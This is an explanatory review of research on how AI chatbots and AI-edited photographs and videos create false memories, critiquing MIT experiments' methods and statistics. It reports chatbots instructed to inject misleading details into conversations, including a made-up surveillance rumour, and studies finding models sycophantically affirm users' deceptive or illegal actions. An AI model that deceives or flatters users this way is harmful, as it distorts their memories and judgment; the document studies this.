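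Sycophancy matters more for ordinary chatbots, which are not instructed to defend a false account of a robbery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions were deceptive or illegal. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the models endorsed an average of 47% of a set of plainly problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

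Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, in which a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. The Decoder reports that this effect didn't change significantly when the replies sounded neutral and machine-like instead of warm. If the same holds for witnesses, an interviewing chatbot would have to stop telling them whether their answers were right, because a neutral tone would not be enough to avoid misleading them.

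These results are about approval of what people did, not agreement about what they saw. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, does not distinguish between the two. A model could reassure someone who has been unkind to a friend and still refuse to confirm that there was a getaway car if it knows nothing about one. Models released since the study may also behave differently. Still, an agreeable chatbot could confirm a detail that a witness misremembers, much as the MIT researchers instructed theirs to do, without anyone having planned it.

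### Would a person, or a simple script, have had the same effect?

The experiment did not compare the chatbot with a human interviewer. If a person reading out GPT-4's replies misled witnesses just as often, the replies themselves would be the danger, and AI would matter mainly because it can deliver them cheaply to any number of people. If the person misled witnesses more often, replacing a human interviewer who gave such replies with a chatbot that gave the same ones would reduce the harm.

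An older experiment with a robot comes closest to this comparison. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (2013), Bethel, Eakin and colleagues showed 101 people a slideshow of a crime. Either a person or a small humanoid robot then interviewed them, with or without misleading information. The misinformation had a large effect when it came from the human (a difference of 0.83 standard deviations) and no detectable effect when it came from the robot. In Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, Bethel explains that the scripts were identical and that the team told the human interviewers to be as robotic as possible.

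The contrast between the human and robot interviewers is less firm than the title suggests. Like Chan and colleagues with their one-week results, Bethel and colleagues tested each interviewer separately rather than comparing the two directly. A rough calculation from their figures gives a P value of about 0.08 for the difference. Chan and colleagues also cite a more recent experiment in which a social robot misled people about as much as humans did. The computer scientist Bilge Mutlu suggested at the time that people might be immune to robots because robots were unfamiliar and gave none of the usual social cues. If so, that immunity probably no longer applies to chatbots, which many people now talk to every day.

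A student thesis from the same university, *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers* (Buchanan, 2017), suggests a different explanation that fits the MIT result rather well. It found that human interviewers gave children more affirmation and encouragement than a robot did, and that misleading information affected the children's memory less when the robot asked the questions. On this reading, the robot was safer because it couldn't respond, whereas a language model can, and the MIT researchers used one to give the kind of affirmation the robot lacked. What witnesses believe about the interviewer may matter less. *Look into my eyes*, a study of on-screen interviewers, found that telling adults a human or a computer was in control made no difference to how much they correctly recalled.

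The experiment also didn't test a chatbot that gave fixed replies to people's answers. The misleading questions took a yes or a no, so the researchers could have written ten replies in advance, one for each answer to each of the five questions, and had the pre-scripted chatbot display them. If those replies had misled people as much as GPT-4's did, the experiment would have repeated an old finding about feedback, and software from the 1990s could have produced the same effect. A language model would probably still have had an advantage with people who answered in their own words. A simple script has no reply for a witness who says they aren't sure there was a tattoo, whereas GPT-4 could contradict that witness and explain away the doubt. No later experiment on witnesses appears to have made this comparison, although it would cost little to run.

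### AI interviewers without instructions to mislead

The third missing condition is a generative chatbot with the same questions and different instructions. One version would acknowledge each answer without judging it. If its users made fewer errors than the original chatbot's users, the cause of the extra errors would be the original's endorsements and contradictions. If they made just as many, the cause would be conversation with a language model itself. Another version would correct the false premises and tell people that the robbers came on foot. Its users might well have fewer false memories than people who filled in the form, which misled them without correcting them.

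Later experiments address parts of this question. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) tested a chatbot that takes a brief first statement from a witness. ChatCharlie asks straightforward questions modelled on British police guidance and stores the answers without assessing them. Ninety people witnessed an event. Ten minutes later, a third of them gave an account to the chatbot, a third gave one to a person, and a third gave none. A week later, a human interviewed everyone in full. Those who had used the chatbot recalled an average of 57 of 111 possible correct details, compared with 52 for those who had first talked to a person and 38 for those who had given no first account.

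A chatbot can therefore question witnesses and leave them with more accurate information to report. The evidence on invented details is less clear. Dando and Adam write that both groups with a first interview invented fewer details than the control group, but in their table both groups have higher averages, at 1.63 for the in-person group and 0.87 for the chatbot group, compared with 0.73 for the control group. ChatCharlie also didn't ask misleading questions or comment on the answers, so the experiment can't show what a neutral language model would have done with the MIT questions.

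Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, varied a language model's instructions. Their 28 participants watched a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery, then wrote a witness statement with help from GPT, either in its default form or with instructions based on a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall more closely. In the default condition, people who thought they understood the event well were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. Some default users asked GPT for details they might have missed, though its answers could only be guesses. This could plausibly lead to false memories even without malicious instructions. But the experiment had no group working without AI, and its sample was too small to settle much.

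Child witnesses have received more attention, partly because interviewers often question them badly. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT or untrained students question 78 children aged six to eight about a short video. Children questioned by ChatGPT gave fewer false details, about 2.1 each compared with 3.5 for those questioned by students. However, ChatGPT asked fewer than half as many questions, and the number of false details per question did not reliably differ. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to use open questions wherever possible, but only one in 435 of its questions was open.

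In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 an even plainer instruction, never to ask leading questions, and had it interview simulated children. It asked nearly 18 questions per interview that experts advise against, compared with about seven for professionals. The category includes harmless repetition and yes-or-no questions as well as suggestive ones. GPT-4 did far better than psychologists when it only had to write the next question for an interview excerpt, so its difficulty seems to be keeping to the rules during a live conversation. Simulated children have no memories to distort, but in *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), real children made more errors about central details when a language model wrote the questions, though each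 question also drew out more correct details. When the model only made friendly conversation beforehand, the children's later recall improved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and newer ones may follow interviewing rules better.

Milne and May, who study police interviewing, may provide the most direct test of the MIT explanation. They report from ongoing research that AI systems that validate and elaborate on people's accounts, instead of passively receiving them, reduce the accuracy of recall and increase errors. This is close to comparing the generative chatbot with a neutral one, but they have not yet published the effect size or the number of participants. For now, the best comparison between a misleading language model and an honest one is the article experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues.

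## What happened when a chatbot slipped errors into a discussion of an article?

Unlike the witness study, the article experiment had an honest chatbot as well as a misleading one. It also tested whether false details do more harm when a chatbot mixes them into a discussion than when they appear in a written summary. The question matters well beyond police work because many more people will ask a chatbot about something they have read than will give one a witness statement.

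### The articles, the five conditions and the test

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 180 people through CloudResearch, a service that, like Prolific, finds participants for online studies. Hedrih (2026), who describes the procedure in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* for the psychology news site PsyPost, gives their average age as 35, with equal numbers of men and women. A random draw gave each person one of three articles to read, about shoplifting in the UK, drug development or elections in Thailand. After a short filler task, a second draw assigned 36 people to each of five conditions:

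- In the control condition, people received nothing further before the memory test.
- In the honest summary condition, they read an AI-written summary that kept to the facts in the article.
- In the misleading summary condition, the summary mixed false details with true ones.
- In the honest chatbot condition, they discussed the article with a chatbot that presented its facts correctly.
- In the misleading chatbot condition, the chatbot worked false details into the discussion.

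The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries and ran the conversations. The test had 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten were about the article's key points, and five were about the false details. People answered yes, no or unsure, and rated their confidence each time.

The questions were about what the article contained, so they tested source monitoring more directly than the robbery questions did. Someone who answered yes to a critical item after talking to the misleading chatbot had come across the claim a few minutes earlier and mistakenly placed it in the article. Readers of the misleading summary could also have reached the same answer by sensible inference. A summary is supposed to contain only what is in the original, so they had good reason to say yes to a point they had just seen in the summary, even if they didn't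 remember it from the article.

### How the chatbot introduced a false detail

*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous blog post about the study, gives an example from the shoplifting discussion. The chatbot responds to the user's remark about regulation by mentioning rumours that government security grants for small shops are a cover for funding surveillance. It then asks what the user thinks about the balance between security and privacy.

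This is built much like the question about the security camera in the robbery study. The user can give a thoughtful answer about privacy without considering whether the rumour is true. Loftus has also studied a political version of the technique, the "push poll", in which a pollster hides misinformation in a question. Flam's example is asking people what they would think of Joe Biden if they knew he had been convicted of tax evasion (he had not). Loftus told her it was chilling to consider how effectively AI might do this at scale.

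The chatbot in the example also ties the falsehood to something the user has just said and asks the user to think about it, neither of which a summary can do. But it offers the claim only as a rumour and never says that the article mentioned it. If many people later attributed claims like this one to the article, they were not simply trusting a bad description of it.

### Errors in the five conditions

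Users of the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of any group. Readers of the misleading summary had slightly more than the control group and the two honest groups, but Hedrih reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The four most useful comparisons are these:

| Comparison | What it isolates | Reported result for false memories |
|---|---|---|
| Honest chatbot and control | Discussing the article with an AI | No difference reported |
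| Misleading and honest chatbot | False details in a conversation | More with the misleading chatbot |
| Misleading and honest summary | False details in a text | Slightly more with the misleading summary, not significant |
| Misleading chatbot and misleading summary | Conversation instead of text | Significantly more with the chatbot |

In their abstract, Pataranutaporn and colleagues rank the conditions but give no error rates, and Hedrih and Flam do the same. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* states that the misleading chatbot made false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading the article alone. That figure warrants some caution because the post also implies that everyone read all three articles, when each person read one. Anyone can check the figure using the survey data and analysis code that Pataranutaporn and colleagues have put online.

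Even if the ratio of 2.92 is right, it is hard to interpret without the control group's rate. If the control group wrongly said yes to 10% of the critical items, the chatbot group did so on about 29%, and most of the chatbot's attempts failed. With a control rate of 20%, the chatbot group's rate would be about 58%, so most attempts would have succeeded. The ratio also compares the chatbot group with people who received no false details, so it can't be used to compare conversation with text.

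### Did the misleading summary have any effect?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in the abstract that the misleading summary "increased false memory occurrence", which seems to contradict Hedrih. Both statements can be true, because the average was higher but chance could explain the difference. Someone who reads only the abstract would probably think the increase is better established than it is.

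The misleading summary most likely did mislead some people, but the experiment was too small to confirm it, so the result does not show that such summaries are harmless. With 36 people in a group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. Correcting for the ten pairwise comparisons among the five conditions would raise that threshold. Written misinformation has long been known to distort memory, and flawed AI summaries of video did so in the Georgetown experiment.

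The small groups also affect how to interpret the headline result. As with the "more stable" memories in the witness study, a significant effect for the chatbot and a non-significant one for the summary would not show that the chatbot was worse. But on its project page, the MIT Media Lab reports a direct comparison, describing the chatbot's rate of false recollection as significantly higher than that of "traditional text-based misinformation delivery methods".

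### What the honest chatbot adds

The honest and misleading chatbots used the same model to discuss the same articles, and both conversations delayed the memory test. The main difference was that the misleading chatbot introduced falsehoods. Its users made more errors than the honest chatbot's users, so the falsehoods must account for much of the harm, and a conversation with GPT-4o was not enough to cause it. The press has mostly overlooked this result.

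The comparison between the honest chatbot and no intervention is less conclusive. Hedrih groups the control condition with the honest ones and mentions no difference between them. But with groups of this size, the true difference could be almost half a standard deviation in either direction even if the averages were identical. An honest conversation could plausibly help, as ChatCharlie's interviews did, by making people go over the article again. It could also do some harm if the chatbot adds true facts from elsewhere that people later attribute to the article, though the five critical items might not detect that kind of error.

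The honest conditions also allow a fairer comparison between conversation and text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people gave false answers to 40% of the critical items after the misleading chatbot and 20% after the misleading summary. The chatbot would seem to add 20 percentage points. But if the rates were 15% for the honest chatbot and 10% for the honest summary, five of those points would come from chatting itself and only 15 from conversation amplifying the falsehoods. Researchers can test directly whether the gap between chatbot and summary is larger when both mislead, but this takes a larger sample. With 36 people per condition, they could reliably detect a difference between the two gaps only if it exceeded about 0.9 standard deviations. Neither the abstract nor Hedrih's article mentions such a test.

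### People also recognised fewer of the true points

People who used the misleading chatbot recognised the fewest of the ten points that really were in the article. Pataranutaporn told Flam that people who received misleading summaries also retained less of the real information, but Hedrih reports that this drop was not significant, so the evidence is much stronger for the chatbot.

This loss is evidence against the possibility, left open in the witness study, that the chatbot only made people readier to say yes. In the article experiment, the right answer to the ten questions about key points was presumably yes, so a greater readiness to say yes would have raised people's scores on them. Instead, the misleading chatbot's users said yes more often to false points and less often to true ones. They had become worse at telling the two apart, which is better evidence of a real effect on memory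 than a high count of false answers alone.

It is less clear why they remembered less true information. The false details may have interfered with memories of the article. A simpler possibility is that discussing secret surveillance left less time for what the article said about shoplifting, whereas an honest discussion went over it again. People who noticed something odd in the conversation may also have begun to doubt everything and answered "unsure" more often. Participants' lower confidence in their correct answers would fit this last explanation.

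### Were the two misleading conditions a fair match?

The researchers could conclude that conversation itself makes false details more likely to create false memories only if the chatbot and the summary presented the same details the same number of times, to people who spent about as long with each. The published descriptions don't indicate that the researchers matched these conditions, and doing so would be difficult. People read a summary of fixed length at their own pace, but in a conversation they also spend time writing replies, and the chatbot can return to a false detail whenever they respond to it. That repetition alone could produce more false memories.

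The mismatch could also hide some of the chatbot's effect. A summary can show all five false details to every reader, but a chatbot may never get the chance to introduce some of them if the user wants to talk about something else. If the misleading chatbot's users met only three or four of the false details on average and still made more errors, each detail had a larger effect than the totals suggest. Researchers could settle this by counting the false details in each conversation, or by testing a summary that repeated each detail as often as the chatbot did.

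According to *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, the researchers had a more psychological explanation: readers stay critical of a static summary, but in a conversation they cooperate and follow the AI's reasoning. The error counts can't distinguish this explanation from the effects of extra repetition or extra time. Earlier research with people also gives some reason to doubt it. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, an experiment with 120 participants, false details had less effect when they came from a confederate (someone secretly working with the researchers) than when they came in a written statement (P = 0.028). The difference was small, explaining about 4% of the variation, but it was in the opposite direction from the MIT result. People may give more weight to a chatbot that seems to know the article than to another person who might be misremembering.

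The extra thinking or repetition that a conversation involves seems to explain the result better than confusion between similar-looking sources. A summary resembles an article far more than a chat does, since it is continuous prose on the same subject and contains none of the reader's own words. If resemblance were the main cause of the errors, the summary should have misled more people than the chatbot.

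### Susceptibility

The researchers asked participants how familiar they were with AI, how good they thought their memory was in general and for visual and verbal information, and how much they distrusted official information. Distrust could well matter for a false detail like the one about surveillance, because people who tend to distrust the government might easily believe they had read it.

The only widely circulated finding on susceptibility is that people with more education were slightly more likely to form false memories. It comes from the blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, which suggests that educated people engage more deeply with the AI. Chan and colleagues found no clear association with education, and only 72 people in the article experiment received any false details. A slight tendency in such a small sample is weak evidence for the post's warning that "the more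 educated you are, the easier you fall".

### How far the result extends

Participants took the test in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether they would still have attributed the false details to the article a week later. Forgetting could reduce such errors if people lost the false details themselves, or increase them if people forgot only that the details came from a chatbot. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* found no detectable effect of a one-week delay on how often people endorsed false details, but the misinformation in that study did not come from an AI.

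The comparison with eyewitnesses is also limited because participants read about shoplifting instead of seeing it, and Hedrih points out that the articles had no particular personal relevance for them. Participants also had only one source of information, whereas someone reading the news can usually reread the article or find another. The experiment did not test experts, who might recognise a false claim about their own field. With only 12 people per article in each condition, it also could not reliably show whether the chatbot was as misleading about drug development as about Thai elections.

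The researchers instructed the chatbot to deceive, so their result applies most directly to a company, government or hacker who controls what a chatbot tells its users. The experiment is quite realistic for that case, because the deception required only instructions to a commercially available model. It is much less informative about the accidental errors of ordinary chatbots. Those errors may be just as fluent, but the chatbot has no instructions to steer the conversation towards them. How much harm they do also depends on how often they occur, which the experiment was not designed to measure. The honest chatbot in the experiment is closer to what most users encounter, and there was no sign that it caused additional false memories, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase.

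## What did the experiment with AI-edited photographs and videos find?

Psychologists were changing people's memories with doctored photographs long before generative AI. In a 2002 experiment, half of the participants were misled by doctored childhood photographs of themselves on a hot-air balloon ride that relatives said had never taken place. Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event. Doctored news pictures can also distort memories of public events. In *Changing History* (2007), Agnoli, Dario Sacchi and Loftus showed Italians either original or altered pictures of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 protest in Rome against the Iraq war. There were 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory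 can be manipulated by photos* (2007). Those who saw the altered Beijing picture gave higher estimates of the crowd, and those who saw the altered Rome picture remembered more violence, damage and injuries.

### The photographs, the edits and the test

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women, aged 20 to 73, in the United States through CloudResearch. As a cover story, they told participants that the task was to look at some pictures, then at "filtered" versions of them, and give feedback on the filter. Participants therefore had no particular reason to memorise anything, although the consent form mentioned that the study might involve deception.

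Participants first had two minutes to flip through 24 photographs, much as they would on Instagram, an average of five seconds each. The photographs included politicians shaking hands, views from a trip and a portrait of an astronaut. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, participants saw a second set of pictures labelled "AI-enhanced image" and could no longer go back to the first. They took the memory test in the same session, with one question about each original photograph. Participants saw the photograph with the key detail masked, so they could tell which picture the question was about without seeing the answer. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure.

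In a two-by-two design, each group's second set contained either edited or unedited pictures, shown as either stills or videos. For the edited sets, the researchers changed 12 of the photographs with the AI tools in Adobe Photoshop. Some edits changed people, for example by altering the gender of someone in a group. Others added or removed objects, such as a stop sign or military uniforms, or changed the surroundings, such as the time of day. For the video sets, the researchers used Luma's Dream Machine to animate each photograph into a five-second clip, and mostly left the motion to the program.

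The test has a clear advantage over the one in the witness study, where the right answer to every critical item was no. Here some questions were about things AI had added and others about things it had removed, so people who tend to agree with everything would not automatically score higher for false memories. But including questions about removed things stretches the term "false memory". Someone who says there were no uniforms in a picture that had them may not have noticed the uniforms, which falls well short of remembering something that was not there.

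### Errors in the four groups

| What people saw the second time | Share of critical items answered wrongly | Wrong (of 12) | Unsure (of 12) | Right (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unedited photographs again (control) | 18.9% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| Videos of unedited photographs | 23.7% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

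The headline ratio of 2.05 compares the 4.6 wrong answers out of 12 in the last row with the 2.3 in the first. Even in the worst-affected group, people gave the right answer slightly more often than the wrong one.

The best evidence that the edits themselves mislead people comes from comparing groups that saw the same format. Editing added 1.5 wrong answers among people who saw stills (P = 0.00025) and 1.8 among those who saw videos (P = 0.00006). The control group also differed clearly from the group that watched videos of edited pictures. The preprint describes these P values as corrected for multiple comparisons, but they reproduce its overall test statistic only if they are uncorrected. The conclusion holds either way, because all three P values stay below 0.001 after the correction.

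The four groups did not differ detectably in their false answers about the 12 photographs that were never edited (P = 0.72). If seeing edited pictures had made people generally careless or suspicious, they should have done worse on these photographs too. The edits therefore seem to have distorted memory only of the pictures that AI had changed.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues still report four groups of 50 in the abstract of the conference version, but the detailed results in the preprint don't quite fit those sizes. The preprint's averages correspond to whole numbers of answers only if the control group had 49 people and the group that saw edited stills had 51. A difference of one participant per group has no practical effect on the results.

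### Did video make the edits more misleading?

Videos of edited photographs produced the most false memories, but the extra 0.9 wrong answers per person compared with the edited stills could be due to chance. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that moving pictures "significantly amplify" the distortion, yet their preprint lists no significant difference in false memories between those videos and the stills. The P value for that comparison, calculated from the ones the preprint does list, is about 0.08 before correction and 0.10 after.

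There is better evidence that people gave fewer right answers after seeing the videos. The difference (5.3 against 6.5) was significant (P = 0.008), as was the difference on a score that combines accuracy with confidence (P = 0.03). People seem to have remembered the originals less well after videos of the edits than after edited stills, but these results are not enough to show that they formed more false memories.

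The two-by-two design allows a more powerful comparison between everyone who saw videos and everyone who saw stills. The video groups made about 0.7 more errors per person. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a P value of about 0.01, so video may well have had some effect. But video added 0.6 errors when the pictures were unedited and 0.9 when they were edited, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is what one would expect if video caused a few extra errors whether or not the pictures were edited. The word "amplify" suggests the stronger claim that movement makes a false detail more convincing.

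It isn't obvious why a video of an unedited photograph would mislead anyone. One possible reason is that the software has to invent five seconds of movement, which may change a face or reveal something the photograph didn't show. People might also remember a still photograph better after seeing the same still again than after seeing a moving version. Neither explanation fits very well with the results for the 12 unedited photographs. The video groups presumably saw these as videos too, but they didn't make detectably more errors on them.

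Viewing time could also have affected the results. Twenty-four five-second clips take two minutes to watch, but people can look through stills as quickly as they like. The preprint gives a time limit for the first set but not for the second. If the groups shown stills went through them quickly, the video groups had longer to absorb the false details, and an experiment with equal viewing times might find a smaller difference.

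The researchers also write in the preprint that they believe theirs is the first study of how manipulated videos affect false memory. This is wrong, although generative video was new. The preprint itself cites earlier research on deepfakes (convincing AI fakes of real people) and false memory, and psychologists had used doctored video since at least 2009. Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009), in *Digitally manipulating memory*, had people copy simple actions and then showed them doctored videos suggesting that they had performed others. When the participants returned two weeks later, the videos had often distorted their beliefs and memories about what they had done. Imagining the actions had a similar effect, and combining this with the videos had a stronger one.

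Another doctored video persuaded people to testify against someone. Medical Xpress' *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* (2009) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people to sign a statement only if they had seen a case of cheating for themselves. Nearly 40% of those who had watched a doctored video of it signed, and another 10% did so when asked again. Among those who had not seen the video, 10% signed if told that it existed and about 5% if told only of the cheating. Seeing the footage had a much larger effect than hearing about it. The MIT experiment had no comparable group that received the false details in words.

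### Faces, objects and surroundings

The preprint also breaks the errors down by what the AI had changed. The first three rows of this table give published averages, which are consistent with exactly three photographs per row. These rows cover nine of the 12 edited photographs, and the last row gives what the overall averages imply for the other three.

| What the edit changed | Control | Videos, unedited | Stills, edited | Videos, edited |
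|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| Remaining three photographs (calculated) | 31.3% | 36.0% | 37.9% | 39.3% |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that edits to surroundings caused the largest increase in false memories, to 2.2 times the control rate. Their averages give a ratio of 3.5. The 2.2 figure matches the ratio for edited stills of people, so it may be a mistake. The ratio for surroundings is high mainly because the control group made few errors on those pictures. In percentage points, the increase from control to videos of edited pictures was largest for people, at 26 points, compared with 24 for surroundings and 21 for objects. The researchers' suggestion that details about people are "less susceptible to additional distortion" therefore depends on using ratios,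 and the percentage-point increases could support the opposite conclusion.

Three photographs per type are far too few to rank the types, because one picture with an unusually forgettable face could change the order. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and ran no significance tests on it.

Turning the edited pictures into videos raised errors by 16 points for edits to objects, 8 or 9 for surroundings, 4 for people and 1 for the remaining photographs. The three pictures with edited objects, apparently the ones with the stop sign, the military vehicle and the missing uniforms, therefore account for more than half of the overall difference between the edited stills and the videos made from them. A moving vehicle may be harder to overlook than a parked one, or those three clips may have been unusual in some way.

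Editing also seems to have had little effect on the remaining three photographs. The control group already got almost a third of the questions about them wrong, and videos of the edited versions raised this by only eight percentage points. On the nine photographs that the researchers classified, the error rate rose from 14.7% to 38.4%, a factor of 2.6. The published ratio of about two averages some pictures where the edits worked very well with a few where they hardly mattered.

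The researchers did test the results by subject, with four edited photographs each from daily life, news, and documentary or archive material. The four groups of participants differed significantly for each subject, though least clearly for daily life (P = 0.005). This is some evidence that a single odd picture didn't produce the whole effect. Still, the very small P values in the main analysis show only that the result would probably hold for other people who saw these photographs. With 12 edited pictures, the size of the effect for a different set is much less certain.

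### Age, scepticism and familiarity with filters

Of the seven characteristics tested in a regression, only age was significantly related to the number of false memories (P = 0.010). Each additional year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this small, and it is small per year, but it adds up to about 0.9 fewer for a 58-year-old than for a 28-year-old, roughly the same as the difference between the edited stills and the videos of edited images.

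The researchers take the result to mean that younger people are more susceptible to AI edits, perhaps because they are used to filtered pictures and trust them more. The regression cannot establish this because, like the one in the witness study, it has no term to test whether a characteristic changes the effect of the condition. Younger participants may have made more errors in every group, including the control group, if they looked at the photographs less carefully. Correcting for all eight coefficients (two of them for gender) would also lower the significance threshold to about 0.006, and the result for age would not be significant. Agnoli and her co-authors found that their altered protest pictures affected both younger and older adults.

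Neither scepticism nor familiarity with AI filters was significantly related to the number of false memories (P = 0.17 and P = 0.65). Pataranutaporn and colleagues infer that "anyone, regardless of their background or expertise" could be misled. The experiment found no evidence that either protects people, but it was not a good test of whether they do. The scepticism questions were about distrust of official information, such as whether official media provide false information, and a person can distrust the government and still believe a photograph of a wedding. For familiarity, the margin of error is wide. Compared with people at the bottom of the seven-point scale, people at the top might make almost one fewer error or more than one extra error.

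### Did the label fail?

These errors occurred even though every picture in the second set had a label. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that labels alone may not be enough, and recommend labels that prompt viewers to think about whether a picture is accurate. Flam wrote in her column that the manipulation works even when people know they are looking at AI-generated images.

The label did not prevent the effect. Whether it reduced the effect is unknown, because no group saw the edited pictures without a label. If such a group had made errors on 60% of the critical items, the label would have prevented about a third of those errors, but if the rate had been 39%, as in the group that watched videos of edits, the label would have prevented none.

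The wording was also a very weak warning. People could easily take "AI-enhanced" to mean that software had brightened the colours, especially after hearing that they would be giving feedback on a filter, rather than that someone had added a military vehicle. The control group saw the same label on unaltered photographs, so it was not a reliable sign that anything had changed. In remarks to New Scientist quoted by MIT News, Chan, a co-author, proposed a much blunter tag saying "this was a doctored photo", or a way for users to keep a memory as it was.

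Nash tested a label similar to Chan's tag, with discouraging results, in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*. The study showed 203 people in Britain a picture of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. One group saw the genuine photograph. Another saw a doctored version in which an artist had added protest placards and riot police, and the runner looked worried instead of jubilant. A third group saw the doctored version with a prominent note saying it was Photoshopped. Both doctored versions led people to think that protesters had made up a larger share of the crowd, and the answers of the groups with and without the note did not differ significantly.

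In a small pilot, 27 of 32 volunteers could repeat the gist of the note, so people had not simply overlooked it. In two further experiments, Nash used pictures of the 2011 royal wedding with deliberately clumsy edits, including a police motorcycle without a front wheel. These also raised estimates of the number of protesters. When he combined all three experiments, the obvious fakes seemed to have a slightly smaller effect than the convincing ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A label might therefore help a little. Nash asked about people's beliefs about a public event, which is not quite the same as testing their memory of a photograph they have just seen.

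Nash, Wade and Brewer (2009), in *Why do doctored images distort memory*, offer a possible reason. They found that doctored images work in at least two ways, by making a false suggestion more credible and by making it feel familiar. Even if a label warns people not to trust a picture, they have still seen it, so when they later ask themselves whether there was a stop sign on that corner, the image of one comes to mind easily. Earlier research that Nash cites found that warnings given before people see misleading information tend to reduce its influence but rarely eliminate it.

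### What would people have remembered without a second look?

The control group saw the true photographs a second time, so its error rate of 18.9% is likely to be lower than it would have been had they seen them only once before the test. The gap between the groups therefore includes both the harm from seeing a false version and the loss of a second look at the true one.

Suppose, for illustration, that people with no second viewing would have made errors on 25% of the items. The videos of edited pictures would then have added about 14 percentage points, instead of the 20 that separate them from the control group, and the ratio would fall from about two to about one and a half. The true rate could be higher or lower than 25%. A fifth group that played Pac-Man for a little longer instead of having a second viewing would have been enough to measure it.

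The right comparison depends on the situation. Someone looking through old pictures on a phone will see either the original or an edited version, so the researchers' control group is a sensible comparison for them. Someone who saw a news photograph last week and now comes across an altered copy on social media probably wouldn't have looked at the original again otherwise, so the experiment may overstate how much the altered copy worsens their memory.

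### Would edits by hand have had the same effect?

No group in the experiment saw photographs that a person had edited without AI. The results therefore show that the AI edits caused errors, but not that they were more misleading than a skilled artist's edits would have been. There is little reason to expect that they were, since a stop sign that looks real should have the same effect on memory however it was added, and the hand-made edits in the protest, torch relay and royal wedding pictures all had some effect.

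Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue more convincingly that AI removes the labour of doctoring pictures. That argument concerns how many altered pictures people will see, which the experiment did not need to measure. AI can also turn a still photograph into realistic video, which would have been impractical for most people to do by hand, but the evidence of an additional effect is weakest for the videos.

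The experiment also lacks a comparison with people who edit pictures themselves. The researchers chose to study edits made by others, such as a news site, a camera's automatic filter or a relative. They suspect that people who make their own edits may eventually forget doing so and be misled in the same way, and they recommend testing this. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) have since studied people who edit photographs with generative AI, and found that editing was itself an experience of remembering, with both good and bad effects. Editing could make people more aware of what they changed, or give them a second, more pleasant version to remember.

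The photographs in the MIT experiment also had no personal meaning for the participants. They saw a picture of a stranger's wedding for five seconds, and their only memory of the event was of that picture. A wedding guest would have other memories to check an edited photograph against, such as the speeches or the weather, and might immediately reject a change to the bride's expression. A guest might also look at the photograph dozens of times over many years, whereas the participants saw the edited pictures once and took the test a few minutes later. The balloon experiment suggests that pictures can mislead people even about their own lives, but it also used repeated interviews and exercises in imagining the event, which the MIT researchers did not.

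## Were people more confident in their false memories?

Much of the October 2026 coverage repeated the researchers' claim that people who had seen altered pictures were too sure of their mistakes. In their preprint, Pataranutaporn and colleagues call the high confidence perhaps the most disconcerting part of their results, and the MIT Media Lab says on its project page that edited visuals increased confidence in false memories. The evidence for higher confidence is much weaker than the evidence that people made more errors.

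### Confidence after the photographs

For each answer about the original photographs, participants rated their confidence from 1 ("extremely lacking confidence") to 7 ("extremely confident"). These are the averages for wrong answers about the 12 pictures that had edited versions:

| What people saw the second time | Confidence in wrong answers | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The unedited photographs again (control) | 4.54 | 2.04 |
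| Videos of unedited photographs | 4.38 | 2.22 |
| Edited photographs | 5.03 | 1.09 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 5.41 | 1.45 |

All four averages are above the middle of the scale, but none is close to certainty. The published figure of 1.19 times the control group's confidence is the ratio of 5.41 to 4.54, which are about 0.9 points apart. Ratios mean little on a scale like this because they depend on how the options are numbered. If the researchers had numbered the same seven options from 0 to 6, the ratio would have been 1.25.

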